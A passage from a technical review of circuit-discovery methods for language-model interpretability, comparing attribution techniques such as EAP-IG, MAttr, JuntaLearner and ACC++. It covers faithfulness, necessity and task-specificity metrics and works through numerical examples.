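The ensemble improved on EAP-IG by 21%, 15% and 5%. GIM, a single method, matched or beat the ensemble on CPR, but the ensemble had a lower CMD on the color questions (0.04 compared with 0.10). Exact patching had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small but fell behind on Qwen, even though it measures each edge's effect directly.

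By September 2026, the mask-learning method MAttr was first on MIB's official leaderboard. Arora and colleagues report an average score of 5.6 for its edge circuits, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. The leaderboard uses the private test set, so these scores aren't directly comparable with GIM's 2.13 on the public test set. Researchers can still submit new entries, so the ranking may change.

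### How much of the lead is overshoot?

A CPR of 5.6 requires extreme overshoot. The full model contributes 0.25 to the score, so MAttr's smaller circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of about 7. In the example at the start of this section, that would mean a logit difference of 34 instead of the full model's 4.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined MAttr's released whole-component circuits for MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, this time counting addition and subtraction separately. They split CPR into the area below a faithfulness of 1 and the area above it, and found that most of MAttr's lead over JuntaLearner came from the area above. JuntaLearner did better on CMD. Summed over the twelve combinations, its 1 − CMD was 9.1 out of a possible 12, while MAttr's was 1.0, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. The random edge rankings in the earlier table averaged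 0.72, although circuits of edges and of whole components aren't strictly comparable.

The poor CMD probably comes mostly from training on the logit difference, since training with KL divergence largely avoids overshoot. But overshoot does not explain all of MAttr's lead. In the same test, MAttr's average faithfulness rose earlier than JuntaLearner's as the circuits grew, so its small circuits preserved task performance better. The comparison used only one untuned run of JuntaLearner for each combination.

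Edin and colleagues object to judging methods by CMD because it can penalize a method for correctly identifying a component that works against the answer. Suppose one component contributes +3 to the logit difference, another contributes −2, and six more contribute +0.5 each, for a total of 4. Ranking by magnitude puts the negative component second, so the two-component circuit has a logit difference of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.25. If a method gave the negative component a score of zero, its two-component circuit would have a logit difference of 3.5 and a faithfulness of 0.88. CMD, the distance of faithfulness from 1 averaged over all eight circuit sizes, is 0.36 for the method that ranked the components correctly and 0.20 for the one that missed the negative component.

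The problem arises here because support for the answer is spread over many weak components. With contributions of +3, +2, −1 and 0, correctly ranking the −1 third gives a three-component circuit that matches the full model, while ranking it last gives one with a faithfulness of 1.25. CMD can therefore help or hurt a method that finds negative components, depending on how the effects are distributed.

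### Giving small circuits more weight

Since the aim is usually to find a small circuit, two groups have proposed summary scores that average over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1% to 2% of the model then counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

Arora and colleagues' *compactness* replaces the size of the logit difference with a yes-or-no test of whether the circuit scores the clean prompt's answer above the corrupted prompt's answer. Compactness is the average pass rate over circuit sizes, with size on a log scale. If circuits of 1%, 10% and 100% pass on 60%, 90% and 100% of prompt pairs, the average is 0.75 over the first tenfold increase in size and 0.95 over the second, so compactness is 0.85. On a linear scale, the same results would average 0.93, because most of the range lies between 10% and 100%.

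Overshoot can't raise compactness, since logit differences of 0.1 and 34 both count equally as passes. But the test also ignores partial progress, so a circuit that raises the logit difference from −4 to −0.1 gets the same result as one that leaves it at −4.

By this measure, MAttr's lead was much smaller. It was ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the kind of component. Drawing small budgets more often during training could put it ahead, but this lowered its CPR somewhat. Older kinds of mask trained for a single size had high CPR but lower compactness than even plain attribution patching.

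Vaidyanathan and colleagues' *circuit recognition score* (CRS) can summarize faithfulness or other measures. It caps each value at 1 and takes a weighted average over the tested sizes:

CRS = sum of [weight × min(1, value)] / sum of weights

Each weight is the spacing between neighboring sizes on the logarithmic scale. For MIB's ten sizes, every circuit gets roughly a tenth of the total weight, and the four circuits of 1% or less together get about 39%, compared with 1.4% in CPR.

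The choice of summary can change which of two methods ranks higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking recovers the behavior even with the smallest circuits, while the other recovers nothing until its circuit contains about 1% of the components, and then overshoots.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early ranking | Late ranking |
|---|---|---|
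| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late ranking scores slightly better on CPR and CMD, because failing at the smallest sizes barely affects its scores. The early ranking scores clearly better on CRS, and it is the better choice for a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand. But CRS gives a faithfulness of 10 the same credit as a perfect match, so it can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's behavior.

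### Necessity

Faithfulness shows what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is patched, but not whether the model needs the circuit. *Necessity*, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "kill", patches the circuit and leaves the rest to run as usual:

necessity = [LD(full model) − LD(circuit patched)] / [LD(full model) − LD(everything patched)]

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −1 for the fully patched one, as before, and patching only the circuit lowers it to 0.5. The circuit's necessity is then 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. Necessity can exceed 1, and it is about 1.3 for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, because patching them alone lowers the logit difference more than patching all 144 heads does.

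The two measures can completely disagree. If either of two heads is enough for the task (an OR gate), a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0. If both heads are needed (an AND gate), a circuit with only one has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity of 1. A method trained for one measure may therefore do worse on the other. MAttr's training resembles the faithfulness test, and JuntaLearner's resembles the necessity test.

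Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner and MAttr on attention heads, using three models and five tasks. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner had the better necessity score in twelve of the fifteen model-task combinations, while MAttr had the better faithfulness score in eight. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for necessity and 0.59 for faithfulness, and MAttr averaged 0.55 and 0.58, all measured by CRS.

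Exact patching of one head at a time, ranked by signed score, did almost as well as JuntaLearner, at 0.64 and 0.59. Accounting for interactions therefore improved these scores very little on average, although JuntaLearner beat exact patching on Llama-3.1-8B. A tuned version reached 0.67 and 0.61, but the researchers chose its configuration separately for each combination and measure, using the same scores they report, so these results are better than a new user could expect.

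### What the signs contribute

The same experiment tested three scoring methods with two rankings each, one by signed score and one by magnitude. The table gives the average CRS over the fifteen combinations.

| Method | Necessity, signed | Necessity, magnitude | Faithfulness, signed | Faithfulness, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
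| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Signed ranking does better than ranking by magnitude in every case, partly because both measures track support for the right answer. Ranking by magnitude also brings in strong negative heads. These lower the logit difference when the circuit keeps them and raise it when a researcher patches them, so they hurt both scores.

For EAP, changing the ranking affected both averages more than switching to EAP-IG did. With signed scores, plain EAP also beat EAP-IG, whereas EAP-IG does better on MIB. This is possibly because the experiment covered only attention heads, while MIB's circuits include MLP blocks, where simple gradient scores are least reliable.

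Ranking edges by signed score helps only if the method gets the signs right. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, ranking by magnitude gave EAP's circuits a CMD of 0.15, far better than the 0.72 for random rankings. Ranking by signed score gave them a CPR of only 0.26, about the same as the 0.28 for random rankings. EAP found many of the edges that matter but seems to have given some of them the wrong sign. On the same task, GIM had a CPR of 2.02 and a CMD of 0.02. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it better distinguishes positive from negative contributions, which would also explain why its lead disappears on CMD, which ignores the signs.

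EAP-IG's signs were also unreliable in some of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests. In its worst combination, its faithfulness score was 0.24 with ranking by magnitude and 0.07 with signed ranking. Signed ranking also lowered its worst necessity score from 0.13 to −0.03. For exact patching and EAP, signed ranking improved both the average and worst scores. A researcher using EAP-IG on a new task should therefore build circuits with both rankings and test them before relying on the signs.

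## Does a component serve this task alone, and on every prompt?

A component can have a large effect on a task simply because the model can do very little without it. The first MLP block, for example, is essential for both subject–verb agreement and animacy. Tests of faithfulness and necessity can't reveal this, because researchers run them only on the task they are studying. A score is also an average over many prompts, so a component can rank high by mattering a lot on some prompts and not at all on others.

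### Components that recur across prompts

Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and three multiple-choice tasks from MIB. Each task has 1,000 prompts, and the circuit for each prompt is the top 10% of components. The task's circuit is again made up of the components that appear in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

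*Reuse* is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and 63 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 90%. Median reuse was 89% with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP. For individual MLP neurons, median reuse was 4–5% with either method. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit had 2,242.

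Reuse of whole components is high partly because there are so few to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. On addition, EAP-IG's top 10% is almost entirely MLP blocks, about 24 of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so reuse would be high even if those blocks were ranked at random.

A model can also have high reuse without having learned the task. Li and Subramani tracked reuse as OLMo-2-1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. It was highest within the first 32 billion, when the model still performed near chance on most of the tasks.

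### What removing another task's circuit does

To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, Li and Subramani set every component in it to zero and measured the model's accuracy on all six tasks. Their *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove each of the other five. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 68 on average, the gap is 2 points. Removing the addition circuit would then hurt addition barely more than removing another task's circuit.

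| Model | Gap for components, EAP-IG | Gap for components, RelP | Gap for neurons, EAP-IG | Gap for neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

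The component circuits recur across prompts but aren't specific to one task, while the neuron circuits are specific but hardly recur. Overlap explains much of the difference, since component circuits for different tasks share many members, whereas neuron circuits share almost none, except for the two sets of science questions. The neuron circuit for IOI is an exception to this specificity, because removing it leaves the model's accuracy on IOI unchanged.

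Learned features behaved much like neurons, though they might be expected to combine both advantages. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, and the average gap was 28% of the original accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. But the feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, with 226 features on average.

The test probably makes the component circuits look less specific than they are. Setting 24 of a model's 26 MLP blocks to zero is likely to ruin any task, and accuracy can't fall below zero, so one circuit can't do much more damage than another. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The choice of zero as the replacement value matters less, since using average values from corrupted prompts instead raised the mean gap for EAP-IG's component circuits only from 0.7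 to 1.6 points.

A component that appears in only one task's circuit isn't necessarily specific to that task either. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, this time keeping only components that appeared on every prompt, and removed the shared and unshared components separately. The components found only in the addition circuit were specific to addition. Without them, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the unshared components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Some of these components may have narrowly missed the cutoff for the other task's circuit.

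### Net: damage to one task minus damage to others

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned the same concern into a score for a single circuit, which they call *net*:

net = min(1, necessity for the target task) − average over the other tasks of max(0, necessity for that task)

Suppose an IOI circuit has a necessity of 0.9 for IOI and of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 for four other tasks. The −0.2 means that patching the circuit improves that task, and it counts as 0 so that it can't offset damage elsewhere. The average damage to the other tasks is then 0.1, and net is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the average damage were 1.0, net would be −0.1 with the same necessity for IOI.

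Vaidyanathan and colleagues used five tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and entity tracking), so they could check each circuit for damage to the other four. Across three models, JuntaLearner did better on net than EAP-IG and MAttr, and at least as well as exact patching of single heads.

Net and the specificity gap respond to different kinds of sharing. Net is computed by patching the circuit with values from each task's own corrupted prompts, which leaves a component unchanged if it gives the same output on both prompts of a pair. A component therefore lowers net only if it carries information that helps decide the answer in several tasks. For the specificity gap, Li and Subramani set components to zero, which also removes whatever those components do on every prompt, so a component that merely keeps the model working can reduce the gap.

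The choice of other tasks also affects net. IOI relies on induction heads, so patching an accurate IOI circuit should damage induction somewhat. The circuit's net would be higher if the comparison included only unrelated tasks such as addition.

### When tasks share a computation

Low specificity can come from how the model works or from a fault in the method. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also served a task about the colors of objects. They took this as evidence that the model uses much of the same algorithm for both. Li and Subramani object that the overlap could instead come from components that every task needs. Comparing both tasks with an unrelated one, such as addition, would help, because heads that serve IOI and colored objects but not addition are better evidence of a common algorithm.

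The same control would help with MAttr, whose rankings for one arithmetic task also worked on related ones. Components that rank high for several kinds of arithmetic could be doing something common to arithmetic, such as reading the numbers. If so, they would matter much less for tasks without numbers.

Li and Subramani examined the sharing directly in Llama 3.2 3B, where 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. The heads seem to be there for different reasons:

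- Head 4.10 put 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. This is a common pattern called an *attention sink*.
- Head 15.18 put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It attended mainly to the content that decides the answer, with 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI.
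- Head 9.21 divided its attention between the starting marker and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads did.

Head 15.18 may therefore do something similar in several tasks, retrieving the information the question depends on, while head 4.10 shows no sign of responding to the task. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary. It comes from 16 prompts per task and shows where the heads attend but not what information they pass on.

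### One faithful circuit for two tasks

The opposite problem occurs when one circuit covers several mechanisms. Circuit-finding methods average scores over a dataset and return a single circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks to test these methods on a dataset that the model clearly doesn't handle in a single way.

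One pair combined IOI with sequence completion, in which the prompt repeats a list of names and the model has to supply the next one. They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts in GPT-2 small and kept the top 5% of edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |

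Neither task's circuit works well on the other task, and the sequence-completion circuit does worse on IOI than patching the whole model. But the circuit found on the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so its faithfulness alone gives no reason to suspect that the dataset contained two tasks.

The mixed circuit seems to be a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 27% appear in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence-completion circuit, and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains 66% of the IOI circuit's edges and 59% of the sequence-completion circuit's edges. Leaving out the rest didn't reduce faithfulness, so a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, or about 1,600, can include most of the edges that matter for each task. Under a tighter limit, including edges for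 one task would leave less room for the other's, which might reveal that the circuit mixes two tasks.

The two tasks don't have to be equally common either. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten pairs they tested with EAP-IG across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also held with exact edge patching on the GPT-2 pair, so gradient estimates alone don't explain it. With plain EAP it held for seven of nine pairs. One exception mixed arithmetic with entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so EAP had effectively found a circuit for one task.

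### Different circuits for variants of one task

Even prompts that share a task label may rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. Some IOI variants had three people instead of two, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants that differed from it in the same respect, such as the number of people.

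A circuit can score lower on another variant by chance, because of the particular test prompts, so they estimated how large such differences are. They drew two random resamples of the same variant's 200 test prompts, measured one circuit's faithfulness on both, and took the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the *noise floor*, which was typically about 0.056. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness on the other variant was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

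Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit accounts for the other variant. Transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the reverse.

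In some cases the circuit changed gradually. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 lists of eight objects in boxes and varied the position of the box they asked about. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. Circuits for neighboring positions had an edge overlap of 0.60–0.76, while those for the first and last positions had an overlap of 0.41. This looks more like one mechanism that shifts with position than two separate ones.

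Sun found a similar dependence on the prompt in Gemma-2-2B's addition. He divided the task into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, one to eight, in each of the two numbers. He scored every edge for each subtask and compared the rankings. His measure of *circuit stability* is the average similarity between the rankings of two randomly drawn subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, the measure is the lowest of their averages.

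When Sun required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families, including sums with equally long numbers, sums with a longer first number, and sums with a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, the subtasks formed a single family, so their rankings also have much in common. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, and Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't affect a sum.

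Random error alone is unlikely to produce families that match the lengths of the numbers. But a change in ranking may not mean a new mechanism, because a single procedure could depend more on some edges as the numbers get longer. The correlation also covers every edge, including the many that barely affect the answer.

### Grouping the prompts before finding circuits

Since averaging hides these differences, Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups first and finding a circuit for each. Their method, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

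1. Compute every edge's attribution score separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of top edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these long lists of marked and unmarked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Run an existing circuit-finding method on each group.

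In GPT-2 small, DCD-Cluster sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from IOI groups worked on IOI prompts but hardly at all on sequence completion, and vice versa. When the researchers grouped the prompts at random instead, every group's circuit worked on both tasks.

The results within a single task were weaker. DCD-Cluster mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs for random groups. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. Prompts with the same wording may also have similar scores because some edges respond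 to the wording, even if the model chooses the answer in the same way.

Franco and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend finding circuits for individual prompts, after also finding several circuits for IOI.

### Looking for what paraphrases have in common

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, take the opposite approach and look for what stays the same when the wording changes. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), needs no corrupted prompts. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. It works as follows:

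1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt, compute the gradient for each, and average them.
2. Collect these averages for many prompts, keeping each layer's attention and MLP weights separate.
3. In each of these blocks of weights, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
4. Score each attention head or MLP weight matrix by multiplying the block's *consistency* by the unit's share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

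Consistency measures how much the prompts' gradients agree. The method scales each gradient to length 1, averages them, and takes the length of the result. Gradients that all point the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two in opposite directions give 0. All the heads in a layer have the same consistency, so this factor affects only how they compare with other blocks.

SCA can also compare the directions that matter for one head in two tasks. This is more informative than checking whether the head appears in both circuits, because two tasks can depend on different parts of the same head's weights. The overlap is 1 if one task's directions include all of the other's, and 0 if they are at right angles. SCA multiplies this overlap by the geometric mean of the head's importance in the two tasks. With an overlap of 0.8 and importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.8 × √(0.9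 × 0.1) = 0.24. SCA uses these numbers to label each unit as universal, shared within a family of tasks, specific to one task, or mixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and report that it performed about as well as or better than the EAP methods. Its top-ten lists for IOI in GPT-2 small contained only heads from the circuit that researchers had found by hand. Attention heads in early layers were mostly universal, while later layers contained groups that each served one family of tasks.

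These labels depend partly on the families and thresholds the researcher chooses. Writing good paraphrases also takes work, though it avoids having to choose a corrupted prompt. A greater limitation is that SCA averages over the paraphrases before scoring anything. If the model handled two wordings differently, the average would hide the difference, so a stable SCA ranking isn't evidence that the model uses one mechanism for every wording.

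### Noise, several mechanisms or general-purpose components?

Two circuits can differ because the scores are noisy or because the prompts call on different mechanisms. Two circuits can also look alike because both contain components that the model needs for almost everything. Three tests help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Find the circuit again on new prompts of the same kind | Test each circuit on the other's prompts | Remove the components during unrelated tasks |
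|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | The circuit changes | Both work about equally well | No consistent damage |
| Several mechanisms | The circuit stays much the same | At least one works badly | Little damage |
| General-purpose components | They appear again | Both circuits contain them | Large damage |

Repeating the search is the most direct test for noise. Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits shared at least 80% of their connections across three samples of prompts, whereas Rai and colleagues' circuits had a median overlap of 0.45 for pairs of variants that failed in both directions. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the variation. Rai and colleagues' noise floor isn't enough on its own to confirm this, because they resampled the test prompts but kept the circuit the same. Repeating the search on two separate samples of the same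 variant would show how much circuits differ when the mechanism should be the same.

The low reuse of neurons is harder to explain. Some of the 24,000 neurons in each prompt's circuit probably have tiny effects, so noise could determine which ones rank in the top 10%. But reuse was also far lower for neurons than for whole components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%. Different prompts may really depend on different neurons, which would fit earlier evidence that models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics.

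Li and Subramani's experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B gives some support to this second explanation. The model still got every answer right when they removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

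The comparison isn't quite fair, because the top 10% contains about 1,100 to 3,100 features, far more than 256. A better control would remove the same number of features chosen from a different IOI prompt. If that did much less damage, the features that vary between prompts would be part of how the model finds the name, and a circuit built only from recurring features would leave them out.

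## How does a score become an account of what a component does?

If attribution gives S-inhibition head 8.6 a high score on IOI, the model's answer depends on that head. But the score could be just as high if the head copied "Mary" or influenced where another head attends. Researchers can narrow down the head's role by scoring smaller parts of the computation, such as one input to a head, one position in the prompt or one route to the logits.

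### Separating queries, keys and values

EAP scores the edges into a head's query, key and value separately, which gives a first clue to a component's role. If the edge from head 8.6 into name mover 9.9's query scores high and the edge into its value scores low, then 8.6 affects where 9.9 attends, not what it copies. Merging these edges into one score per connection, as Punzo and colleagues did for animacy, hides which of the two a component affects.

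EAP's edges don't show which positions a head moves information between. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) add edges that connect different positions inside an attention head. To score one, they corrupt a single key or value, recompute the head's output exactly, and multiply the change in that output by the gradient there. For a query, they corrupt only its comparison with one position's key.

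Suppose a name mover head at the final "to" gives a weight of 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", and that their values, before weighting, add +1 and −1 to the logit difference. The head contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If corrupting the value at "Mary" changes its +1 to 0, the head contributes −0.1, so the value edge scores 0.9. If corrupting the key at "Mary" makes the two weights equal, the head contributes 0, so the key edge scores 0.8. The scores are similar, but the value edge shows that "Mary" supplies the name, while the key edge shows that information stored at "Mary" makes the head attend there.

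### Scoring each position

Most automatic methods sum an edge's scores over all positions in the prompt, so positive and negative scores can cancel, as they can between prompts. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for IOI with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings. Rankings made with the same method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%.

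Adding up scores across positions can also favor edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions outranks one that scores 10 at a single position, although the second may do something more specific.

Keeping positions separate is easy when every prompt has the same number of tokens. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues use a *schema*, which divides each prompt into labeled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "war" might have the label "subject", and "Black Plague" would have the same label in another prompt. The method works as follows:

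1. Score every edge at every position of each prompt.
2. Add up the scores of edges that connect the same two spans.
3. Average these totals over the prompts and build the circuit from them.

A language model can write the schema and apply it to the prompts. It did better when the researchers marked the tokens with the largest gradients. For Greater-Than, these marks led it to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. Without the marks, it put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful.

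On the Greater-Than task, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from the counting method, because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. The position-aware circuit is still more informative, since it shows where in the prompt each connection matters.

A schema's spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. So a schema that labels the two names in IOI by grammatical role can't cover both "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" when John is the giver in both. GPT-2 small also seems to handle these two orders differently, as described below.

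### Scoring whole paths

Even an edge at a known position can belong to many paths. When a researcher patches the edge from A to B, B's changed output reaches every later component, so the score combines the effects of all the paths that use the edge. *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures one path at a time from the input to the logits.

To measure a path's contribution to the logits, the method removes the first component's output from the next component's input, recomputes that next component, and passes on only the change in its output. The first component's other paths stay unchanged. Suppose A outputs 2, and B doubles its input, which is A's output plus 1 from elsewhere. B outputs 6 with A and 2 without it, a change of −4. Component C receives B's output plus 3 from elsewhere, and outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 5. Normally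 its input is 9 and its output is 4. Passing on the change from B lowers C's input to 5 and its output to 0, so the path through A, B and C contributes 4 to the logits.

There are too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only if the part found so far has a large enough effect. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path contributes no more than its unfinished part. The assumption can fail if two strong paths share the same unfinished part and have opposite effects, because their combined effect may be too small for the search to continue.

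On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the hand-found circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. These figures don't count wrongly included components, so they measure only part of the method's accuracy. On MIB, the version that uses corrupted prompts had a CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 small, among the best at the time, but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5, little better than a random ranking. Brunello and colleagues suggest that their search found too few edges in the deeper model. MIB also requires one score per edge, so they had to sum the scores of all paths through each edge. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what the method adds, which is information about whole paths.

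### Why a head attends where it does

A high score on a query edge shows that one component affects another's attention, but not what information it uses to do so. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ACC++, a method that traces the causes of each attention decision on a single prompt, using one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

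Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is

score = xᵀΩy

where x is the residual stream at the attending position, y is the residual stream at the position it attends to, and the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions u and v, each with a strength σ:

score = sum over pairs of (x · u) × σ × (v · y)

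A pair contributes a lot if x · u and v · y are both large. Since x is a sum of earlier components' outputs, we can divide the contribution among them. Suppose σ = 2, x · u = 1.5 and v · y = 2, so the pair adds 6 to the score. If head 8.6 supplies 1.0 of the 1.5, it accounts for 4 of the 6. Franco and colleagues use the term *signal* for what one component writes along one such direction.

ACC++ works as follows:

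1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends.
2. List every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a possible signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the highest-scoring signals, one after another, until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

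Because the removals accumulate, the method can find several heads that supply the same information, even if removing any one of them would change little. Step 4 also uses the actual softmax. An earlier version used a linear substitute and found many more edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its average circuit had 639 edges, compared with 154 in the current version.

To interpret a signal, the researchers collect the texts where it is strongest and ask a language model for a short description. Another language model then judges whether the description fits those texts better than random ones. The description fit better for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description that passes this test is better than chance but may still be incomplete.

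### Two ways to find the same name

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each of many IOI prompts and grouped the prompts whose circuits used similar signals. In GPT-2 small, the prompts separated cleanly by the order of the names. One group contained prompts like the running example, where "Mary" comes before "John", and the other contained prompts like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160M, the prompts were grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

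Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's circuits but receives very different signals. When "Mary" comes second, four heads mark her name with a signal the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Mary". When "Mary" comes first, that cue would point to "John", and the circuit instead relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

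A head can therefore keep the same role while getting its information in a different way. In both groups, 9.9 copies the name it attends to and might have the same attribution score, but a single explanation of how it finds "Mary" would be wrong for one of them. Wang and colleagues described S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 as turning attention away from "John", whereas here 8.6 helps the name mover match "Mary". These descriptions are hard to tell apart from attention weights alone, because raising one weight lowers the others.

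In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese also shared many components, but some signals were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

ACC++ can trace a signal back to an MLP block, but not to what made the block produce it. It also defines a cause by whether an attention weight falls below a threshold, so a signal it identifies as a cause may not affect the answer. When Franco and colleagues removed some of the IOI signals, task performance often changed measurably, so at least some of those signals do affect the answer.

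### Passing credit back through attention and MLPs

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduced Unpack, which traces through both attention heads and MLP blocks, treating both as lookups. An attention head uses its attention weights to select positions and outputs their values. An MLP block uses its activation function to select neurons, and each selected neuron adds a fixed vector to the output.

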